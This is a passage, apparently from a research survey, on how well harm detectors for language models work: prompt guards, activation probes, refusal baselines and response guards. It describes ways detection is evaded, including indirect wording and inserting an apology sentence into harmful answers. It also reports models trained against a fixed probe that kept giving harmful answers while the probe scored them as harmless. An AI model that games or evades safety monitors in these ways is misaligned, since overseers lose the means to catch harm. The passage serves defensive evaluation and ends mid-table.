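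The study tests seven detectors. Four are text guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons from a written policy before giving a verdict. Two are probes on Gemma's activations, a linear probe at the last token of the request and an attention probe across the whole input. The seventh, Latent Guard, uses Zhao and colleagues' cosine score at the last instruction token as a detector. Each detector's threshold flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives results for the indirect versions, of which Gemma refused 307. The last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly.

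| Detector | AUROC | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

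The linear probe caught 67% of the requests that the model refused and 21% of those it answered. All three detectors that read activations caught more refused requests than any text guard, but fewer answered requests than every text guard except Llama Guard 3. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.91 indicates little about its performance at such a strict threshold.

Every detector flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, while Gemma answered fewer. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones, and the linear probe flagged 43% and 94%. A benchmark of blunt requests therefore tests detectors on the prompts they flag most often, which the model would hardly ever answer.

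Within each level, the answered and refused groups contain different requests, so the model may have answered the milder ones, which the guards could reasonably let pass. Karne checks this by sorting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the pooled recall of the four text guards was 1.13 to 1.88 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. Severity can still vary within a category, so the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording are better evidence, because the request is the same in both the blunt and softer versions.

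A looser threshold catches more of those 344. When the thresholds flagged 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 and the linear probe missed 107. The gap between refused and answered requests narrowed but did not close, and a 10% false-positive rate is high for most services.

Combining detectors helped little. Flagging a prompt when either of two detectors flags it raises the false-positive rate, so both need stricter thresholds to stay within 1% overall. Under that limit, no pair missed fewer of the 344 than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging two detectors' rankings beat the best single detector for only one of the 21 pairs, with 133 misses instead of 153. Using all seven detectors together resulted in 184 misses.

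The text-guard results also hold for a second target model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect versions. The guards caught refused requests 1.0 to 3.4 times as often as answered ones. The probe results come from Gemma alone.

### Softer wording lowers the model's own reading of harm

Softer wording seems to affect the probes because it changes the activations they read. Karne scored requests along Gemma's harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, in standard deviations of harmless prompts' scores. Indirect requests averaged 3.1 when Gemma refused them and 1.2 when it answered, on either side of Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1. On average, the 344 requests scored 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer wording that Gemma answered than in blunt form.

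In Karne's data, answered indirect requests scored lower on average than refused ones on both harmfulness and refusal. Their average on the refusal direction was 2.5, compared with 6.3 for refused ones. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest a different pattern, in which harmful requests that a model answers would score low on refusal but high on harmfulness.

To test whether explicitness itself can change a verdict, Karne steered one of the text guards, Qwen3Guard. The explicitness direction e is the average change in activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request, scaled to length 1. Karne calculated it from half the requests and added it to the other half's indirect versions that Gemma had answered:

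h′ = h + α·s·e

Here h is the activation at a prompt token, s is the average length of the shift from indirect to blunt, and α sets the strength. The text stays the same. The table gives the share of requests that the guard flagged.

| Direction added | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness, harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
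| Explicitness, from harmless prompts only | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the strongest evidence. Its direction comes from 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels, so it can't contain a difference in how openly the prompts state a harmful aim. Steering along it still made the guard flag nearly every request. The second row is weaker evidence, because removing one harm direction may leave information about harm in others. Steering harmless requests in the same way would show whether the guard then flags any request, even a harmless one. The experiment also covers only one guard, so the link between explicitness and the scores of Gemma's probes remains a correlation.

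### Retraining a guard on several wordings

If a guard treats indirect wording as a sign of safety, training it on harmful requests in several wordings should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, each time resetting the threshold to give 1% false positives on WildChat. In the table, the second column covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly, and the last column covers 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

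| Training data | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Safe XSTest prompts flagged | Caught on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% |
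| The same, with harmless alarming words and a penalty | 87.6% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |

Training the guard on three wordings of the harmful requests, but not of the harmless ones, raised recall from 24% to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Most indirectly worded prompts in its training data were labeled unsafe, so it learned to associate indirect wording with harm. Adding harmless prompts in all three wordings cut those false positives to 1.1%, with recall at 89%. Loosening the original guard's threshold would not have achieved this, because it caught only 68% of harmful requests even at a 10% false positive rate.

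The remaining problem is false positives on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as those in XSTest. The guard with 89% recall flagged 9.4% of these, compared with 0.4% before retraining. The last version in the table roughly halved that rate by adding safe prompts with alarming words to the training data and penalising the guard for changing its earlier scores on harmless prompts. But it caught only 23% of harmful requests that use persuasive arguments, compared with 36% without these changes.

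Adding the wrong safe examples to a guard's training data can sharply reduce its recall. When Karne combined the original harmful requests with 1,350 safe prompts from OR-Bench, recall on answered requests fell to 3.5%. Those safe prompts tend to approach sensitive topics indirectly, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect requests as safe.

The gain was smaller on the 24 other test sets, so some of the near-perfect recall is probably due to the test requests sharing the training data's style. Karne retrained Llama Guard 3 and got a similar result, but did not retrain the probes.

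### The model's refusal as a baseline

If detectors mostly catch requests the model refuses, an operator could just flag the refusals. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use refusal as the baseline for detectors on 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They call a detector "faithful" if its score depends on how harmful the request is rather than on whether the model is about to refuse.

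Their test set has 1,712 harmful prompts, reworded with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and 536 harmless prompts that contain alarming words or look like jailbreaks. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then compared how many harmful prompts each detector caught.

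Qwen3-8B, for example, refused 28% of the harmful prompts (about 480). Latent Guard, applied at the last template token, missed 7% of these (about 34) but flagged 14% of the roughly 1,230 that the model answered (about 170). In total, it caught nearly 140 more harmful prompts than the model refused, a gain of 8 percentage points.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) | Models where it beat refusal | Models where refusal beat it |
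|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | 32.1% | – | – |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 22.5% | 0 | 13 |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 43.9% | 12 | 0 |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 31.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe, last template token | 30.1% | 1 | 7 |
| TF-IDF | 23.9% | 1 | 11 |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 32.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 9 | 2 |

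The counts include only models where the 95% confidence interval excludes a tie. Both linear probes and the two simple text classifiers had 2,000 training examples per class. Latent Guard used 100, following its original recipe.

At the last instruction token, the linear probe did about as well as a text-only classifier and as using the model's refusal as the detector. Its one clear advantage over the classifier was on persuasive prompts, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. Moving Latent Guard to the last template token nearly doubled the share of harmful prompts it detected. It may have detected harm better there, or it may only have measured the model's decision in more detail than a yes-or-no refusal shows.

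To find out, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar compared pairs of models on the prompts that one refused and the other answered. For models A and B, they calculated

Π = AUROC(A's detector for A's refusals) + AUROC(B's detector for B's refusals) − 1

If both detectors give each prompt the same score, an AUROC of 0.7 for A means 0.3 for B, because B answered every prompt that A refused, and Π is 0. If each detector predicts its own model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, Π is 0.4. Latent Guard had a Π of 0.05 at the last instruction token and 0.42 at the last template token. Using the probability that the model's first word begins a refusal as the score gave a Π of 0.49.

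The study tested 38 combinations of detector, token position and training data. Those with a Π of at least 0.25 typically caught 4 to 10 percentage points more than the refusal, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3. When the training data grew from 100 to 2,000 harm-labeled examples per class, the linear probe at the last template token went from beating the refusal by 8.2 points to trailing it by 2.5, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. One would expect this if the gain came from reading the decision to refuse.

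Detectors that didn't follow the model's decision clearly beat the refusal in one case. With thresholds set only on harmless prompts containing alarming words, the linear probe at the last instruction token caught 47 percentage points more than the refusal did. But at that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, while the refusal flagged 4%.

Both studies find that detectors catch refused requests more often than answered ones. Detectors at the last template token caught them 4.1 to 6.4 times as often, and the activation-based detectors in Karne's table caught them 2.8 to 3.2 times as often. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar accept Karne's explanation for the last instruction token, which is that explicit wording could raise both the detector's score and the chance of refusal. They argue that a detector at the last template token misses the same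 harmful requests as the model because it reads the model's decision.

"Answered" means different things in the two studies, which makes the ratios hard to compare. Karne used language models to judge each response. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. When a language model checked 135 such answers that three of the models gave to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. Much of the advantage at the last template token may therefore come from detecting refusals that the phrase list missed.

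A detector that only matches the refusal's overall catch rate can also still be useful, because it may catch different prompts. If the model refused none of the 31.5% that the linear probe catches, the two together would catch about 64%, though with more false alarms. Recall on answered prompts is therefore a better measure of what a detector adds to a model that already refuses some prompts.

### Predicting which jailbreaks will succeed

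The detectors described so far learned to recognise harmful requests or refusals. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes on whether a jailbreak worked. They put 300 harmful requests into 35 jailbreak formats and kept the plain versions, which gave 10,800 prompts. An automatic grader judged whether each of five models had produced the harmful content. The probes learned from equal numbers of successes and failures. They used the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers in the main version.

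The table gives the range across three kinds of probe: a linear probe, a small neural network and a small transformer. For the last column, the researchers left each of the ten most successful attack types out of training in turn and tested the probe on the type they had left out.

| Model | Success rate of the best attack | Accuracy on known attack types | Mean accuracy on unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
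| Gemma (7B) | 35% | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 40% | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 14% | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral (8B) | over 90% | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | over 60% | 79–81% | 41–51% |

The prompt activations predicted well whether known types of attack would succeed, even though no prompt-only detector can predict differences between answers to the same prompt. Accuracy was much lower on unseen types for every model except Ministral. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt.

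The probes may instead have learned which jailbreak formats tend to work. If one format succeeded 90% of the time and another 10%, a classifier that recognised the format and ignored the request would be right 90% of the time. It would have no basis for predicting whether a new format would work. The success rates in this dataset vary enough for this shortcut to help. On Ministral, half the attacks succeeded no more than 26% of the time, while the best succeeded more than 90% of the time.

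The threshold also partly explains the low accuracies on unseen attack types. The probes were trained on data in which half the attempts succeeded, but each of these tests appears to keep the attack's own success rate. No attack on Llama 3.2 worked more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time, far more often than the probes were. AUROC would show whether the probes still ranked successful attempts above failed ones. Calculating it separately within each attack type would also rule out the shortcut, because the prompts would share a format and differ only in the request.

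## What response-side detectors respond to: refusal, compliance and content

A response-side detector can check whether the model refused, while a prompt-side detector can only predict it. Refusals are nearly always harmless, so a classifier can label most responses correctly just by recognising refusals. These tend to open with an apology, keep a formal tone and stop after a sentence or two, while harmful answers tend to open by agreeing and continue with paragraphs or numbered steps. A classifier can therefore use the opening, tone or length to predict the label without having learned anything about harm.

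### How refusal comes to stand for safety

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues audited two datasets that developers use to train guard models, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
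|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

A rule that labels every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would be right on 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. Training on such data therefore does almost nothing to teach a guard to check what comes after an apology.

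Feng and colleagues trace the imbalance to developers taking harmful responses from models without safety training, as the Qwen Team did, and harmless ones from models that refuse. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to the same eight models, with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. A model told to refuse usually writes a plain refusal, and a model told to comply usually leaves out the apology, so this method also produces few responses that mix the two. The team added answers with caveats and warnings because an early classifier had mislabelled them. But most of those answer harmless prompts, so they give a guard few examples of harmful answers with disclaimers.

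*Aegis2.0* (2025) describes the opposite problem. Its responses came from an early Mistral model that complied with many harmful requests, so the dataset had too few refusals. The team used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, to write 5,200 more harmless responses. Some refuse directly, and others offer different help, explain the risks or steer towards a safer topic. These additions keep the link between refusal and safety, but they also give a guard model examples of harmless replies that contain no apology.

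### Adding a refusal to a harmful answer

If a guard relies on the wording of refusals, adding that wording to a harmful answer should make the guard pass it. Feng and colleagues tested this on nine guards by inserting one of three refusal sentences, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", while leaving the prompt and the original response unchanged. As controls, they inserted "The capital of France is Paris", a remark that the topic involves safety considerations, or "Here is the information you requested".

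They measure the effect by the detection failure rate:

detection failure rate = (harmful responses that the guard flags as written but passes after at least one of the three insertions) / (all harmful responses)

Suppose a guard flags 7 of 10 harmful responses. One refusal sentence makes it miss two of the seven, another makes it miss one of the same two, and the last makes it miss a third response. The refusal sentences make the guard miss three responses it had flagged, out of 10 harmful ones, so the rate is 0.3. The rate can't exceed 0.7, because the guard had already missed the other three.

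The table gives results for sentences placed at the start of the harmful responses in WildGuard's test set.

| Guard | Training data | Caught as written | Failure rate, refusal sentences | Failure rate, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
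| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's failure rate was 37.72% with the refusal sentences and 0.71% with the controls. It had caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses as written, so the refusal sentences made it miss more than half of those it had caught. The sentence quoted above was enough on its own to cause all of these failures.

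The evidence is much weaker for some of the other guards. For the larger Llama Guard 3, refusal sentences caused failures on only about six more responses than the controls. The gap is equally small for the larger Qwen3Guard. Its whole control rate comes from the remark about safety, so it seems to respond to any cautious sentence about as much as to a refusal.

The failure rates are consistent with the training-data explanation. For the guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train, refusal sentences raised the failure rate at least 10 percentage points above the controls, compared with at most 1.4 points for the two guards trained on Aegis data. But the guards also differ in size and underlying model, and two guards with undisclosed training data did nearly as well as the Aegis pair. Training the same model with and without the imbalance would test this explanation directly.

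In the three guard families that come in two sizes, the smaller guard generally failed more often, by an average of 6.3 to 7.5 percentage points across two test sets and three positions in the response.

### Wording and position

WildGuard's failure rate rose as the inserted sentence became a more complete refusal. "Fulfill your request" had no effect, "I cannot" produced a failure rate of 4.6%, and "I cannot fulfill your request" produced 21.4%. Putting an apology before the full sentence raised the rate to 37.7%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard responds to the intent to refuse, not just to single keywords.

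However, completeness can't be the whole explanation. "I cannot provide information or guidance on this topic" is also a complete refusal, but WildGuard's failure rate with it was only 7.1%. The three main test sentences are based on the most frequent refusals in WildGuardMix, so familiar phrasing probably contributes too. GuardReasoner's 1B version was more vulnerable to the sentence about information and guidance (18.9%) than to any of the three main ones.

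The shortcut also works outside the opening. The next table gives average failure rates for the seven guards not trained on Aegis data. The last three columns show their rates after a repair described below.

| Test set | Start | Middle | End | Start, repaired | Middle, repaired | End, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard test set | 16.4% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 test set | 20.4% | 19.7% | 25.3% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
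| BeaverTails | 17.0% | 16.8% | 18.3% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

WildGuard did worst when a refusal was added to the end of Aegis responses, with a failure rate of 59.4%. The smaller Llama Guard 3 model failed on 39.1% of the same responses, which is four in five of those it had caught before the refusal was added. The control sentences were placed only at the start of responses, so some of the failures at the end might have happened with any harmless closing sentence.

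### Harm verdicts and refusal verdicts

A guard might pass the altered answers because it now classifies them as refusals. Feng and colleagues could check this for five of the guards, which also output a refusal label. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, the refusal label also changed from compliance to refusal in 61.6% of cases. The share was 65.5% for the smaller GuardReasoner model and 41.6% for the larger one, and 34.9% and 18.6% for the two Qwen3Guard models. In the remaining cases, the harm verdict changed but the refusal label did not.

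The two verdicts are therefore related but do not always change together. This is weak evidence that they depend on different parts of the guard, because a label changes only when a score crosses a threshold. A sentence might raise the estimated probability of refusal from 0.1 to 0.4 and leave the label at "compliance". Comparing the underlying probabilities would show how closely the two verdicts move together.

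### Deleting the components behind the shortcut

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. Their method divides a guard's attention heads and neurons into a part to keep and a part to delete. It looks for the division that minimises

10 × (error of the kept part on correct verdicts) + (error of the deleted part on mistaken verdicts) + 10 × (share of components deleted)

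The kept part has to reproduce the guard's original output on ordinary refusals and compliant answers, while the deleted part has to reproduce the mistakes that the refusal sentences cause. The last term keeps the deleted part small, and it ended up being 0.7% to 8.6% of components, depending on the guard.

Average failure rates with the refusal at the start of a response fell by about four fifths on the WildGuard and Aegis test sets. The method used only examples of this kind, but failures also fell when the refusal was in the middle or at the end, so the same components seem to be involved at all three positions. The guards still recognised real refusals, and F1 on that task changed by at most 2.1 points. The results depend heavily on the choice of components, since deleting only neurons brought WildGuard's failure rate at the start to zero but reduced its F1 for harm from 75.9 to 41.6.

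Some of the improvement may come from the repaired guards flagging more responses overall. The repaired version of the larger Llama Guard 3 caught 77.3% of harmful responses as written, up from 62.4%. These rates and the published F1 scores imply that its false alarms on 1,406 harmless responses rose from 37 to 90. WildGuard's rose from 29 to 47. Lowering the original guard's threshold would probably also reduce failures, so a fair comparison would set both versions to the same false-positive rate.

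### Apologies, length and style in other judges

All nine guards also read the prompt, so these tests don't show how a response-only classifier would behave. The tests also count only harmful answers that the guards start to classify as harmless. A classifier that has learned to associate compliance with harm could make the opposite mistake and flag a harmless answer because it opens with "Here is the information you requested". The researchers used that sentence as one of their controls, but added it only to harmful answers.

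Related tests on general-purpose language models suggest that sensitivity to apologies is common. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models to judge which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of wins for the apologetic version minus the percentage for the original. GPT-4 Turbo scored 97, GPT-4o 83 and the larger Llama 3 66. Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2, while the smaller Command R chose the original more often, scoring −49.

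Such a test exaggerates the effect, because the apology is the only difference a judge can base a preference on. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models and added the apology to one model's responses, that model's win rate rose by at most 15 percentage points. With Command R as the judge, the win rate again fell, this time by 8 points. An apology can therefore also count against a response, so a detector's sensitivity to it has to be measured.

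Length had much less influence on these judges. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword responses to make them longer without changing their meaning, win rates in the comparison between models moved by less than 2.5 points for every judge. A small classifier trained on short refusals and long harmful answers could still rely on length. Kadadekar tested twelve surface features, including length, and found that they predicted response labels somewhat better than chance, but this result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of layout.

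Style can change verdicts even without an apology. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels for the rewrites agreed with those for the originals at least 99% of the time. The table shows how four judges handled the originals and the stories.

| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
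|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the judges flagged fewer stories, both harmful and harmless, apparently because the narrative form lowered their scores. This would be expected if they score text as more harmful when it looks like ordinary instructions. The result for WildGuard is uncertain because each class has only 50 responses, so a change of 10 percentage points is five responses.

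Lists are a typical format for instructions, but rewriting harmless responses as lists did not raise any judge's false-positive rate. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) also reports mainly missed harmful responses rather than false alarms. Its judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Appending a claim that a harmful response was safe rarely changed the verdict, which suggests that this judge does not pass a response just because it contains reassuring text. Neither study added a compliant opening to harmless answers, so the number of false alarms that would cause is unknown.

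### Probes on response tokens

How a refusal sentence would affect a probe depends on the sentence's position and the pooling rule. Adding a refusal after an existing answer doesn't change the activations at earlier tokens, so maximum pooling can't return a lower score than before, but mean pooling can. If 100 answer tokens score 1 on average and 10 refusal tokens score −4, the mean falls from 1 to about 0.55. A last-token probe would score only the end of the refusal. A refusal at the start may change the activations at every later token, so the score could fall under any pooling rule.

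*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides indirect evidence about what probes on response tokens detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models to give answers that a harmfulness probe scores as harmless. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusal behaviour had been removed and a Mistral model that was never trained to refuse. They trained the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, giving each token the label of the whole answer. The models then answered new prompts, and the training penalised each response token by

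penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

Here z is the probe's score, and positive values indicate harm. A token with a score of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.5, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. A second term discourages changes in how the model answers ordinary requests.

When the probe stayed fixed during training, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until both lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. A newly trained probe could still separate the harmful answers from the harmless ones. After such training, a low score from the old probe does not indicate whether an answer is safe.

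When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers became much less common. But the models almost never refused. In the versions selected for further tests, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to 100 harmful prompts. The other responses included three kinds of harmless or useless text:

- Soft refusals steer towards something harmless without saying no. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.
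- Pseudo-compliance looks like the requested answer but leaves out or fakes the harmful substance, for example with code that calls functions that don't exist.
- Disrupted text repeats phrases, counts upwards or breaks off. It made up a large share of the responses, especially from Mistral.

The models lowered their probe scores without refusing, so the probes did not respond only to refusal. The result doesn't show that the probes ignored refusal, because an explicit refusal might have lowered the score just as well. The models started with little or no tendency to refuse, which may have made other changes easier to learn. Nor does it show that the probes recognised safe answers, since the training also led to broken text.

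The probes may have responded partly to the prompts. The harmful and harmless answers in their training data came from different prompts, and activations at response tokens contain information about the prompt. If so, the model could lower the probes' scores by representing the request as innocent. The fajita recipe is consistent with this explanation, but the study doesn't test it.

New probes trained on the finished models reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on held-out BeaverTails answers, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. In one harmless recipe from the trained Llama model, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the answer's average score was low. Vocabulary can therefore mislead a probe on the response side as well, and maximum pooling would make this worse. The study reports no score for a classifier that uses only words, length or refusal phrases,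 so it is unclear how much of the AUROC these cues could account for.

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) removed some of these cues. They cut each response to the part that showed whether the model gave in to the user, then removed examples until conversations in both classes had the same average length. Their probes still had an AUROC above 0.90 on the type of sycophancy they were trained on. Length could still be a cue, since one class could contain both very short and very long conversations, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that other incidental differences probably remain. A similar design for harm would compare harmful and harmless answers of equal length, with refusals either left out or spread across both classes.

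### When refusal is a fair cue

It is reasonable for a detector to give refusals low harm scores where refusals are harmless. In GR-Train, 99.4% of refusals of harmful prompts are harmless. A guard that missed all 114 exceptions would miss only 0.6% of the harmful responses to those prompts. Responses that refuse and then do harm anyway are rare in such data, so the high failure rates with inserted sentences show a weakness but don't measure the error rate on ordinary conversations.

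The inference becomes unreliable when someone can influence the wording of a response without changing how harmful it is. For example, a user could ask a model to begin every answer with an apology. A model trained to pass a guard's checks could also learn to add one, much as the models in the probe study learned to get past a fixed probe.

It also matters whether the whole response is a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) scores every response twice, once for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once for harmful content, because a phrase doesn't show what the rest of the response contains. The harmful-content score comes from Llama Guard 2. If that model is as sensitive to refusal wording as the smaller Llama Guard 3, the two scores are less independent than they appear.

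Compliance and harm match best for direct, single requests. *MUSE* (2026) compared WildGuard's harm verdicts with another model's judgement of whether the response fully complied. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 direct requests with a single response. Because compliance was rare, chance alone would give about 95% agreement, based on the reported κ of 0.65. On 290 exchanges from longer attempts to draw out harmful answers, agreement fell to 62.1%. It was 78% when partial compliance also counted as compliance, so part of the disagreement comes from partially compliant answers.

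The reverse inference, from compliance to harm, is much weaker. Even among compliant responses to harmful prompts, 22% in WildGuardMix and 12% in GR-Train are harmless. In ordinary use, most compliant responses answer harmless prompts. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, a model answers 950 harmless requests, refuses 40 harmful ones and gives harmful answers to the other 10. A detector that only recognises compliance would flag all 960 answers, of which 10 are harmful, so its precision would be about 1% and its AUROC 0.52. On the 50 harmful requests alone, the same detector would have a precision of 100% and an AUROC of 1.0.

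A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is evidence that the response is harmless. It is also evidence that the request was harmful, because models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. A response-only classifier could therefore learn to give refusals high harmfulness scores if it is trained on prompt labels, and low scores if it is trained on response labels.

Researchers can measure how much a response-side detector depends on refusal by calculating its AUROC on compliant responses alone. In WildGuardMix, the detector would have to separate the 8,341 harmful answers to harmful prompts from the 2,294 harmless ones. A detector that only recognises refusals would score about 0.5, so any higher score would have to come from something else in the answers.

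## How early in the response the outcome can be read

A detector can also read the prompt and only the first k tokens of the response. At k = 0 it is a prompt-only detector, and once k reaches the length of the response it is an exchange classifier. Testing it at several values of k shows how early in the response a harmful outcome can be predicted. If the prediction comes early enough, an operator can stop the response before the user has read much of it.

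### Cutting responses short

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra and colleagues tested five classifiers that they had fine-tuned on prompts with full responses. They kept each test prompt and cut the response to between 0% and 100% of its tokens, in steps of 10%. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. For four of the five, most of the gain had come by 10%.

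The 85–95% figure overstates how informative the start of the response is, because four of the classifiers already did fairly well without the response. DeBERTa-v3's AUPRC was 0.444 from the prompt alone and 0.683 with the full response, so it started at 65% of its final score. If it reached 90% of its final score with the first 30% of the response, that portion would account for only about 71% of the improvement. Llama Guard 3 is a clearer case because it started near chance. Its AUPRC rose from about 0.05 to 0.78 with the first 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it, so the first 30% accounted for about 87% of the improvement.

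In the same test, Mishra and colleagues measured precision, recall and F1 at a fixed threshold, chosen to give the best F1 on full responses. Hiding part of the input shifts the scores, so on partial responses this threshold can miss harmful cases even if the ranking is just as good. It can also flag too many harmless ones. When given no response, Llama Guard scored almost every conversation above the threshold, so its recall was high and its precision was near zero. AUPRC uses no threshold, so this problem doesn't affect the 30% result. Training only on full responses may still have lowered AUPRC on partial ones.

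Cutting each response to a percentage of its length can also reveal the outcome. Thirty per cent of a 20-token refusal is 6 tokens, and 30% of a 400-token set of instructions is 120, so a classifier could separate the two by the length of the fragment. A live monitor lacks this cue because the response's full length isn't yet determined. Cutting every response after the same number of tokens would largely remove the cue.

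The study scores each fragment separately and doesn't run a monitor that stops the response at the first alarm. Such a monitor could raise a false alarm at every check. With ten independent checks, each wrong on 1% of harmless responses, it would interrupt 9.6% of harmless responses (1 − 0.99^10). Successive scores for one response tend to be correlated, so the real rate would be lower, but probably above 1%.

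### Training on unfinished responses

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor for unfinished text. It scores each token as the model writes it, using the prompt and the response so far, and stops the response once a set number of tokens (at most ten) have scored as harmful.

This training needs a label for every token. For a dataset of 29,000 prompt-response pairs called FineHarm, the researchers had a language model judge each sentence, then marked content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. The monitor learns from these labels and from the label of the whole response. A third term in the training ties the two together:

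penalty = −log(1 − r + r·t)

Here r is the estimated probability that the whole response is harmful, and t is the highest score of any token. With r at 0.9 and t at 0.2, the penalty is −log(0.28), or 1.27. Raising t to 0.9 cuts the penalty to 0.09. The term penalizes the monitor for rating a response as harmful without flagging any of its tokens.

The table compares the monitor with ordinary classifiers built on the same Qwen2.5 models and trained on full responses. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses.

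| Model size | Ordinary classifier, full response | Ordinary classifier, token by token | Streaming monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
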